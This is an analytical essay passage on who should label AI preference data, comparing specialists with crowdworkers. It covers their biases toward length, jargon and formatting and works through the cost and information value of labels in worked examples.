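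The roughly 200 annotators all came through Prolific, a recruitment site. For each pair of responses, they marked one as clearly or slightly better, or called a tie. They also compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and explained their choices. The dataset was used to study which comparisons to send to people and which to AI models.

The experts in MultiPref aren't necessarily specialists in the subject of every prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that MultiPref's creators judged expertise by education, such as whether someone had a bachelor's or graduate degree. A physics degree, for example, wouldn't help an annotator much in judging an answer about the drug methotrexate.

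*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers' labels with experts' labels. The main analysis used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, so that no disagreement within a pair had to be resolved. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons, often because one group called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

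That 9.2% is about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the whole dataset. Jha regards it as a minimum because unanimous comparisons are probably easier than the rest. When Jha included the other comparisons and tried several rules for breaking ties, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. The high figures partly reflect the rules, since the experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons and which of them counted depended on the rule.

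The 9.2% doesn't have to come from expertise either. Suppose all four annotators came from one group and were split into two pairs, and each annotator had an 80% chance of picking the more popular response. When both pairs were unanimous, they would still choose opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so this isn't an estimate for MultiPref, but it shows that with only two labels per group, chance alone can produce substantial disagreement between groups.

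Jha's second dataset gives another reason for doubt. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots, and includes labels from the researchers who created it and from experts they recruited. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) says that most of the recruits were graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than typical crowdworkers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. That is almost the same rate as in MultiPref, although neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers.

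Researchers could use MultiPref's individual labels to test whether experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. They would look at the comparisons where the four annotators, two experts and two crowdworkers, split two against two. Four people can be divided into pairs in three ways, so if expertise made no difference, the two experts would be on the same side in one-third of these splits. A clearly higher share would mean the groups had different preferences, but it wouldn't show which group was right.

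### When there is no error to catch

Many disagreements in MultiPref have little to do with mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined a set of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, often more than one for each. Length contributed to 38% of cases, formatting to 20%, vague prompts to 20%, and hallucinations and other errors to 14%.

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. A jeweler might know more about both metals, but couldn't use that knowledge to judge how long an answer the user wanted.

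The 14% may be too low, because a researcher who sorts disagreements can miss the same errors as an annotator. A researcher who didn't know the methotrexate schedule might notice that one answer was much longer and attribute the disagreement to length. Zhang and colleagues accept that errors can be hard to detect. Even so, a company that hires specialists for every prompt would be paying for knowledge that many comparisons don't require.

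### Why the ranking stayed the same

Despite these differences, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels produced the same ranking of MultiPref's six models. A ranking averages thousands of choices, so individual disagreements can cancel out. Suppose two models are compared 1,000 times and the experts reverse 92 of the crowdworkers' choices. If 46 of the reversals help one model and 46 help the other, neither model's win rate changes.

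The reversals in MultiPref didn't fully cancel out, so switching from the experts' labels to the crowdworkers' changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Jha estimates that any two models less than about 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping places, and four of the five gaps between neighboring models were smaller than that. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping.

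When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one of the six models changed place in the ranking in 28% of the samples. More models in the same range of win rates would be closer together, and Jha estimates that at least one would move in 86% of samples with ten models and in almost all samples with twenty. A stable ranking of six models is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter who the annotators are.

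If specialists and generalists rank models the same way, that is weak evidence that their labels would train similar reward models. Suppose 2% of prompts concern drug doses, and specialists reverse every label on them in one model's favor. That model's win rate rises by at most 2 points, which may not change its rank. But a reward model trained on the specialists' labels would learn to favor different doses. Reversals scattered at random across subjects would change the reward model's preferences much less, because they mostly shrink the gaps between its scores without changing which response scores higher.

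Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Jha suggests that the models may have picked up crowdworkers' preferences from their own training data, but had no way to test this.

The models weren't very reliable judges either. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed a model's choice in 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the model. The least consistent model also leaned furthest toward the crowdworkers' choices. A company that uses such a model to check its annotators could mark specialists down for disagreeing with the crowd.

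### Specialists who disagree with each other

MultiPref assumed that annotators within each group wouldn't vary, but its experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Ties account for some of this, because one expert might call a tie where the other saw a slight difference. People with a degree but no specific knowledge of the subject may also disagree more than specialists would.

Experts with long experience and plenty of time still disagree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test built from legal documents, spreadsheets, engineering designs and other real work from 44 occupations. People who worked in the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work by AI models and human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders wrote detailed justifications. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting cases where only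 one of them called a tie as half an agreement.

How worrying 71% agreement is depends on why the graders disagreed. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made independent mistakes, each grader would be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92%. But graders also considered structure, style and relevance, and two careful lawyers can prefer different memos without either having missed anything. If that is why they disagreed, adding graders would only give a better estimate of how many lawyers prefer each memo.

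Professional translators disagree too, even when they only have to mark errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement scores of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and describes these as significantly better than those for other ways of rating translations. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the strictest translator on Chinese to English recorded almost 80% more error points than the most lenient, although each had a similar mix of work.

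Specialists may also struggle to say what they are looking for. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each specialist and checked how often it gave exactly the same score. For seven of the nine, the model's scores matched less often when the specialist's written criteria were added to their background information.

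Lin and colleagues suggest that some of the specialists' judgment relied on knowledge they couldn't easily put into words. They also note that the specialists wrote down their criteria after scoring, so these may have been partly after-the-fact explanations. The method of adjusting the model may also have been at fault. Still, the result is a reason not to discard a specialist's label just because the written reason for it is weak. A pharmacist, for example, might sense that a dose is wrong before working out why.

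### Which group was right

Suppose two specialists choose one response and two crowdworkers choose the other. The specialists may have caught a dangerous dose in the other response. Or they may have preferred a terse, technical answer when the user was a worried patient who needed the plain explanation the crowdworkers chose. Both cases look the same in the data, so telling them apart requires a standard that doesn't depend on either group's preferences.

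| Evidence | People who judged | Check on who was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Subject experts and skilled non-experts | Answers from the experts who wrote the questions |
| Freitag and colleagues | Professional translators and crowdworkers | Errors marked by other professional translators |
| Jha, on MultiPref | Screened experts and ordinary crowdworkers | None |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals only | None |

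GPQA and the translation study support the claim that specialists judge more accurately, at least on questions with definite answers and on errors an expert can point to. Other specialists set the standards for accuracy in both studies, so those standards aren't perfect. Researchers can also create a standard by planting errors in answers, as Wu and Aji did. MultiPref shows only that specialists' and generalists' labels differ, and GDPval has no generalists to compare with its professionals.

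Without such a standard, people may assume the more qualified group is correct. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 160 votes from contests between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models, and asked Berkeley graduate students, whom they called experts, to judge the same responses. The students didn't know which model had written which response, and they checked facts with a search engine.

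| Contest with GPT-4-Turbo | Visitors and student 1 | Visitors and student 2 | The two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement between visitors and students mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This could well explain the results for the comparison with Llama-2-13B. But in the comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo, visitors agreed with one student more often than the students agreed with each other, so there is hardly a gap to explain.

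The students also chose GPT-4-Turbo more often than visitors did, by 6 to 13 percentage points. They may have checked facts and found fewer errors in its answers, or they may have preferred its style. We can't tell which from their choices, which don't record which answers contained mistakes.

### Knowledge or extra time

Even if the students did judge better, their results are at least as much evidence for more time and checking as for expertise. They took 3 to 5 minutes per comparison and had instructions to check the facts, while visitors to the site could vote whenever they liked. The prompts ranged from poetry to programming, so a student often had no special knowledge to use.

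Many projects that hire specialists also tend to give them slower, more careful work. The 484 specialists in *ExpertQA* (2023) had formal education in their field and at least three years of work experience in it, and they spent an average of almost 14 minutes evaluating each answer. They earned $15 an hour, with bonuses when the work took longer than expected, so they had little reason to rush. GDPval's graders took more than an hour. If a company replaces generalists who spend two minutes with specialists who spend fourteen, any improvement could come from the specialists' knowledge, the twelve extra minutes, or both.

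GPQA's non-experts had a lot of time and still did far worse than the experts, so too little time probably doesn't explain the gap. But GPQA doesn't show how well specialists judge when they have to hurry.

To measure the effects of time and expertise separately, a team could give specialists and generalists pairs with known answers and randomly assign people in each group either two or fifteen minutes per comparison. If generalists with fifteen minutes did as well as specialists with two, the team could choose between them on cost. If the generalists still did much worse, the team would need specialists for that subject. If specialists with two minutes did no better than generalists with two, hiring specialists without giving them more time would waste money.

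## Surface preferences that specialists keep or add

Length and polish can still sway an annotator who is good at catching errors. A pharmacist who would never accept a daily dose of methotrexate might choose the longer of two correct answers without checking whether the extra words add anything. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) added errors to long and short answers to test how much errors and length each affect judgments.

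### Planted errors in long and short answers

Wu and Aji took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each. Some versions were correct. Others had one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones, and the rest had correct facts but spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended mistakes. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while some major errors were absurd, such as advice to deal with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

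On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 American crowdworkers together compared all 5,280 pairings of answers, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree then judged a sample of 200 pairings, taking about two minutes for each. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, but they were closer to well-educated generalists than to specialists. Wu and Aji chose them for their education and command of English, and had removed questions that needed special knowledge.

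The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess organizations use to rank players. Each version starts at 1000, gains points when annotators prefer it and loses points when they don't. If its rating is $d$ points above another version's, its expected score against that version, counting a tie as half a win, is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The experts noticed more of the errors than the crowd did. The crowd gave long correct answers an Elo rating of 1091 and long answers with major errors 1025, so the correct answer has an expected score of only 59% against the flawed one. The experts rated them at 1162 and 892, which raises the expected score to 83%.

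In the methotrexate example, though, the wrong answer is also the longer one. The table shows how well each kind of long answer is expected to do against a short correct answer, which the crowd rated 970 and the experts rated 1029. Ratings are in brackets.

| Long answer | Expected score with the crowd | Expected score with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% (1091) | 68% (1162) |
| One minor error | 65% (1074) | 65% (1137) |
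| About three minor errors | 59% (1032) | 49% (1024) |
| About three major errors | 58% (1025) | 31% (892) |

The crowd leaned toward the long answer even when it contained major errors. The experts turned against it as the errors increased, but they penalized a single minor error as lightly as the crowd did. That leniency may be reasonable, because a 100-word answer with one wrong name may be more useful than a flawless 50-word answer.

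Wu and Aji also had both groups rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For helpfulness, the experts rated long correct answers at 1208 and short ones at 979, while the crowd rated them at 1045 and 983. The experts therefore favored length more than the crowd did, although the researchers had defined helpfulness to include depth. The experts' accuracy ratings are harder to justify, because they rated long correct answers at 1180 and short ones at 1040 when neither kind contained errors. Length seems to have made the answers look more accurate.

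Across all the comparisons, the experts still favored longer answers less than the crowd did, and less than two AI models that judged the same answers. But each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, compared with 880 of the crowd's, so the experts' ratings are imprecise. The experts may also have done better because they took more time; a crowdworker could submit a choice after 20 seconds.

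### Cues that specialists resist

Polished language did little to sway Wu and Aji's experts. They rated long answers with correct facts and bad grammar at 1108, and well-written answers with major errors at 892. The crowd rated the two kinds almost equally, at 1015 and 1025. When the experts rated language alone, they put the ungrammatical answers at 992 and the correct ones at 1109, so they seem to have noticed the bad grammar and given it less weight than the facts. Wu and Aji, however, think the experts had trouble spotting language mistakes.

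Formatting affects specialists too, though perhaps differently. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians enter their own medical questions and choose between answers from two unnamed AI models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences. Bold text made an answer more likely to be chosen, but lists made it less likely. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, by contrast, annotators usually picked the response with a list. The clinicians may have found lists a poor way to explain a complicated case. But AI models often use bold text and lists together, so their effects are hard to separate.

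*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that clinicians preferred confident answers to cautious ones. It analysed 5,168 comparisons from a set of 26,804 made by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, who compared answers from 13 AI models without knowing which model had written which. Whether an answer refused or passed the case on to someone else barely predicted which answer a clinician would choose. However, so few answers did either that the study could have missed a modest effect.

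### Cues they share with everyone

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, 2023) provide the clearest evidence that length can sway specialists even when it adds no information. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. The padding repeated headings and summaries, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out answers the reviewer had already given on the form. They then randomly assigned 458 researchers from related fields to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. All 458 had reviewed for the conference or overseen other reviewers.

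On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If we pick one rating of each version of the same review at random, the padded version scores higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Padding most affected ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, raising them by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It even raised ratings of how well the reviewer understood the paper, by 0.25 points.

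The experiment might overstate the problem for preference labels because each researcher saw only one version, and someone comparing the two side by side might notice that the longer one repeats itself. The ratings also had no consequences, so the researchers may not have read closely. But if specialists chose padded answers 64% of the time, training could magnify that preference almost as much as the preference for lists in the earlier example.

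Specialists can also mistake a thorough explanation for a correct one. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Both had the same formatting. Each programmer had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, spending roughly four minutes on each pair of answers. They could run the code and search the documentation, but couldn't look up the original Stack Overflow page.

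The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time, so they weren't simply drawn to ChatGPT's smoother style. But they failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT answered five of the study's eight questions (about 63%) incorrectly, so there is no sign that they preferred its answers mainly when those were right. They could skip questions, so we don't know exactly how many wrong answers they saw.

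In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. With only 56 pairs, they could easily have missed a moderate link. The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so a convincing explanation could still mislead programmers.

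Physicians also tend to choose longer answers. On MedArena, the median preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the median rejected one had 3,804. Length no longer had a significant effect when Wu and colleagues controlled for formatting and for which model wrote each answer. Physicians may still favor longer answers, however. Some of the highest-ranked models also write longer answers, so the analysis could attribute wins to a model's overall quality when they were partly due to length.

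The order of the answers also affects judgments, but apparently not in the same direction for everyone. Wu and Aji's experts favored the answer in second place, while the crowd favored the one in first place. The paper's introduction describes the crowd as almost unbiased, so its preference may have been slight. A team can correct for position preferences without knowing their cause by showing each order to half of its annotators, so that the preferences mostly cancel out.

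### Cues of their own

Professional training can also teach people to prefer certain conventions. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers and three AI models imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were students or former students of graduate writing programs, some of which are among the best known in the United States. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human excerpts with AI ones, though no writer judged their own work. Neither group was told who or what had written the excerpts.

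At first, the AI models worked only from instructions and sample passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), reports that the writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of these comparisons. When the general readers were asked which excerpt was better written, they chose the AI one 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

The writers may have caught real faults. They were less likely to choose excerpts that an AI detector flagged, and features such as clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. A reader who has seen a phrase in hundreds of student stories will tire of it sooner than someone who reads a few novels a year.

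But the writers could also have been favoring a style they were taught. Chakrabarty and Dhillon point out that American writing programs have long taught maxims such as "Show, don't tell", and that these have shaped much of the country's fiction. The writers were comparing AI text with the work of people who had similar training. They agreed with each other far more than the general readers did on which excerpt was better written, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. That agreement could come from good judgment or from having learned the same rules.

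The writers' preference reversed after the researchers trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. The writers then judged the AI excerpt better written 58% of the time, and the general readers did so 70% of the time. The writers therefore weren't rejecting AI text as such, and an AI model can learn to satisfy specialists' literary tastes, much as earlier models learned to satisfy crowdworkers by copying sentences. A developer that trains an assistant on specialists' choices should expect it to learn their conventions along with their knowledge.

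Technical vocabulary could work in a similar way. One example from Bharadwaj and colleagues replaces the advice that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure with a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A cardiologist can read this easily and may not notice that a patient can't. Specialists may also have good reasons for using technical terms, which can be more precise and concise.

Citations seem to have influenced the physicians less than one might expect. On MedArena, having citations didn't significantly affect an answer's chances of being preferred, though the estimate is also compatible with a modest preference for citations. Only about a tenth of the clinicians who explained a choice mentioned references or current guidelines. One noticed that a reference didn't exist, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

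Specialists can also have a personal stake in what they judge. A statistician who has spent years developing a method may prefer answers that recommend it. In a related case from the NeurIPS study, authors rated reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues examined 418 pairs of reviews, each pair rated by the same author, in which one review recommended acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar ratings from other evaluators. Authors scored the favorable review 1.4 points higher on average, about two and a half times the effect of padding. A company should therefore avoid asking specialists to compare answers about their own work or about a dispute in which they have taken sides.

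### Bias or a different standard

Some of these preferences are defensible. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and a specialist may be better at recognizing it. Of the 153 MedArena preferences that came with a written reason, about a third mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. A clinician who prefers the answer with instructions for patients who also have psoriasis, for example, is responding to more than its length.

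Elhassan and colleagues are more critical of clinicians' preferences. Each clinician also scored the two answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities, so the researchers could compare how well different explanations predicted the choices. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction, accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. What the researchers call surface features scored slightly higher, at 0.588.

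However, those surface features were length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness. Completeness isn't a surface cue, since judging it means reading the content. For example, an answer about methotrexate that leaves out the warning against daily doses is dangerously incomplete. The two explanations also overlap, since using all the features together raised the score only to 0.731.

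The clinicians rarely went against their own ratings of accuracy and harm. They chose the answer they had rated as less accurate in 2.1% of comparisons, and the one they had rated as more harmful in 4.0%. In about 37% of comparisons they rated both answers as equally accurate, so they had to choose for some other reason. But these figures don't capture errors that the clinicians missed. If a clinician missed a wrong dose because a long answer sounded confident, they would probably rate that answer as accurate and also prefer it.

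In this data, clinicians had little reason to trust an answer because it was long. Longer answers received a failing score for accuracy about 50% of the time, compared with about 24% for shorter ones, perhaps partly because the longer answers dealt with harder cases.

Specialists and other users can also want different things without either being wrong. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analyzed the scores that 101 readers gave to 1,471 human and AI stories in five earlier datasets. For each reader, they trained a model to predict preferences from 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, responded more to readability and varied vocabulary. The other, mostly critics and others with literary training, responded more to how themes developed and how emotions changed over the story.

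Marco and colleagues argue that these are real differences in what people value, so averaging them away as noise would be a mistake. However, lay readers and critics mostly judged different stories and used different scoring forms, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

Whose taste should count depends on who will use the answer. The clinicians on MedArena appear to have adjusted for this. Presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons they gave for their preferences when the task was communicating with patients, while depth and detail made up 75% when it was paperwork. But these percentages come from a small number of explanations, and clinicians may still misjudge what patients find clear.

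For medical answers, a developer could ask specialists to check the facts and patients to judge whether they can follow the explanation. But separating the questions doesn't help if the annotators can't answer them. When Wu and Aji asked crowd annotators to judge accuracy alone, short answers with major errors scored 955, almost as high as the 963 for short correct ones.

### A test that could separate them

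A team could start with pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in one cue, such as jargon. To make such a pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite an answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites and leave out the original, so any accidental effects of rewriting are likely to appear in both. For medical answers, a pharmacist should also check that the facts still match.

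If specialists consistently choose the version with more jargon, the jargon is influencing them. This may be a bias, or the technical version may be more precise or easier to act on. The team could find out by randomly giving one version or the other to the people the assistant is meant to serve. For example, patients could read one version of an answer about methotrexate, then say how much they would take and how often. If they make more mistakes with the version specialists prefer, the preference is a bias for that audience. If they make fewer, the specialists have a useful standard that a lay annotator might have missed. If there is no difference, the preference is a matter of taste, and the developer can reasonably let users decide.

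The team should then plant the wrong dose in some of the answers and see whether specialists catch it less often in answers with more jargon, since even a cue that usually helps readers can make errors harder to notice. The same procedure would work for length, citations and recommended methods, as long as the team can measure what happens when someone relies on the answer.

Preferences in fiction can't be checked this way, because there is no equivalent of a correct dose to show whether the critics or the general readers chose well. A developer training an assistant to write stories has to decide whose taste it should follow.

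## What a more accurate label costs and when it is worth buying

A developer that has decided whose judgment it wants still has to decide how much of that judgment to buy. Most of the price of a label is the annotator's time, but finding, testing and checking annotators costs money too. For one label, the total is

$$c = \frac{wt}{3600} + \frac{S}{n} + qR$$

Here $w$ is hourly pay and $t$ is the time in seconds. $S$ is the cost of recruiting, screening and training an annotator who produces $n$ labels. Someone reviews a share $q$ of the labels, and each review costs $R$.

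Suppose a pharmacist earns $100 an hour and takes six minutes per comparison, so each label costs $10. If screening costs $300 and the pharmacist completes 100 labels, screening adds $3 per label. A second pharmacist who reviews one label in ten, also at $10 each, adds another $1, for a total of $14 per label. If the first pharmacist completes 1,000 labels instead, the total falls to $11.30.

### Time and pay

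In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues timed annotators as they compared two short AI summaries of a Reddit post. Annotators took 61.5 seconds on average, counting only times between 20 seconds and seven minutes. That range excludes long breaks but also the fastest choices, so the average can't show how many annotators skimmed. The researchers also had 17 annotators compare summaries of the same ten posts, and the annotators agreed with the researchers' choices 81% of the time. At about a minute per comparison, this check takes only about three hours of paid work, though ten posts give a rough estimate at best.

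Longer answers take much longer to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a difficult question and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, the average was 455 seconds, only 9% more.

Those extra 36 seconds seem to have been worth paying for. The researchers had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then trained the model to prefer each new version to the one before. In human judgments, the trained model earned an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the plain choices, so it should beat that model about 73% of the time. The plausible range is wide, from 51% to 81%, and the experiment used a single small model. But reading accounts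 for much of the cost of a careful label, so asking a little more of someone who has already read both answers adds little to it.

Pay varies even more than time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA, a tech workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of the workers given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Short task times may therefore make their labels shallower as well as cheaper.

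Specialists earn several times as much as general annotators. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* (2026), Mercor says its jobs pay about $105 an hour on average and some general tasks pay about $50. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. An AI company that hires through a supplier also pays the supplier's fee.

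Many specialists work only a little at a time, so the cost of screening each one is spread over fewer labels. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or an hour and a quarter of work at the average rate. At seven minutes per comparison, this allows about eleven comparisons a day.

A high rate doesn't guarantee a good specialist. In *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs compares the rates that platforms advertised for work in law, medicine and finance in November and December 2026. Even among jobs open to US residents, the median ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. The platforms may want different specialties, but a gap that large makes pay a poor guide to accuracy.

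The table combines these times and rates, leaving out screening and review. The last row uses GDPval, where professionals spent over an hour on each comparison.

| Comparison | Average time | At $15 an hour | At $105 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short summaries | 61.5 seconds | $0.26 | $1.79 | $6.83 |
| Two long answers | 419 seconds | $1.75 | $12.22 | $46.56 |
| Two long answers, with marked passages | 455 seconds | $1.90 | $13.27 | $50.56 |
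| Professional documents | Over an hour | Over $15 | Over $105 | Over $400 |

Judging long answers instead of short summaries multiplies the price of a label by about seven, and so does raising the hourly rate from $15 to $105. Doing both multiplies it by about 48. Real projects have also paid very little per label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, estimates 10 to 70 cents per comparison, each taking ten seconds to five minutes.

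### How much information a label carries

Whether a more accurate label is worth its price depends on how many cheaper labels it replaces. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, annotators who are right with probability $p$ produce an average of $2p-1$, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect labels.

After $n$ labels, the total favors the correct response by $n(2p-1)$ on average. If the errors are random, the noise in that total grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, as it did with time in the drift-diffusion model. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about $\sqrt{n}\,(2p-1)$. To reach a given ratio, a team needs a number of labels proportional to $1/(2p-1)^2$, so

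$$\text{information per label} \approx (2p-1)^2$$

A label with 55% accuracy scores 0.01 on this measure, one with 65% scores 0.09, and one with 90% scores 0.64. A 90% label is worth 64 labels at 55%, but only about seven at 65%. The measure works best for a reward model that learns from many close comparisons. It undervalues very accurate labels when several people vote on the same comparison.

Collecting several labels for the same item improves accuracy but multiplies the cost. Crowdsourcing researchers have long studied how to get reliable answers from unreliable workers on a limited budget, for example in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011).

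### Three votes on one comparison

In the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, using the majority choice of three annotators instead of one annotator's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If we treat agreement as accuracy, the information in the majority label is $(2 \times 0.77 - 1)^2$, or about 0.29. Had the three annotators each judged a different comparison, their labels would have contained $3 \times (2 \times 0.72 - 1)^2$, or about 0.58. A team with plenty of comparisons to label would therefore get about twice as much information by giving each annotator a different one.

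Spreading them out would be better even if the annotators' errors had been completely independent. The majority would then have been right 81% of the time and carried 0.38, well below the 0.58 from spreading them out.

The gap between 77% and 81% could come from errors the annotators share or from the researchers' own mistakes. Researchers agreed with each other on 73% of one set of comparisons. If everyone's mistakes were independent, each researcher would be right about 84% of the time, and an annotator who agrees with a researcher 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. The majority of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time but would agree with a researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher is sometimes wrong. That is close to the 77% Stiennon and colleagues found, so the small gain from voting is weak evidence of shared error.

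The researchers' mistakes reduce the measured information of both plans by the same proportion, so they don't change the comparison. Shared error would matter more, since neither plan removes it.

Repeated votes still make sense for a test set, where each label needs to be right and volume can't make up for errors. A team can get the same majorities for less money by requesting a third vote only when the first two annotators disagree. Annotators on the summarization project agreed with each other about 72% of the time, so this approach would have required a third vote in only about 28% of comparisons, for an average of about 2.28 labels per comparison instead of 3. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) calls schemes like this adaptive because the labels already collected determine where the next ones go.

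### Fifty times the price for seven times the information

Now compare a quick generalist with a careful specialist. The figures below are assumptions, but the pay is within the range that companies offer.

| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $20 an hour | $100 an hour |
| Time per comparison | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Price per label | $0.33 | $16.67 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 90% |
| Information per label | 0.09 | 0.64 |
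| Labels for $1,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Information for $1,000 | 270 | 38 |

The specialist's label costs 50 times as much as a generalist's but carries about seven times the information, so the team should buy generalist labels if all errors are random. Even by a measure suited to repeated votes on one comparison, the specialist's label would be worth 18 generalist labels, far fewer than the 50 the same money would buy.

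The specialist gives less information per dollar here mostly because each label takes ten minutes. At $100 an hour, a specialist who reached 90% accuracy in 85 seconds would give as much per dollar as the generalist. A pharmacist who spots the daily methotrexate dose on a first reading might manage that, but few specialists could check a full page of claims so quickly.

Costs that don't depend on the annotator also narrow the gap. Suppose each comparison needs a real patient's question, which costs $2 to obtain and strip of personal details. A generalist label then costs $2.33 in total and a specialist label $18.67, so the specialist label costs eight times as much and provides seven times the information. When good prompts are scarce or expensive, it makes sense to get an accurate label for each.

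The same calculation applies to giving generalists more time. Going from one minute to two per comparison doubles the price of each label, so accuracy would have to rise from 65% to 71.2% to break even. In the drift-diffusion model, it rises to only 70.7%. So spending two minutes on one comparison reduces random error slightly less than spending one minute on each of two comparisons.

Reading time changes this result. Suppose an annotator needs four minutes to read both answers and then spends one minute weighing them. A second minute of weighing adds a fifth to the label's price but nearly doubles its information. Long answers therefore justify longer time budgets even when every error is random.

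### When more cheap labels make things worse

All of these calculations assume that generalists are right more often than not. At 40% accuracy the formula gives 0.04, the same as at 60%, because squaring removes the minus sign. Labels that are usually wrong still contain information, but a team has to know they are usually wrong to reverse them. Otherwise it will train on them as they are.

If each generalist has a 40% chance of choosing the safe methotrexate answer, a majority vote of 11 generalists is right only about 25% of the time. One specialist is right 90% of the time. For the price of one specialist label, the team could buy about 50 generalist labels, but their majority would be right only about 7% of the time.

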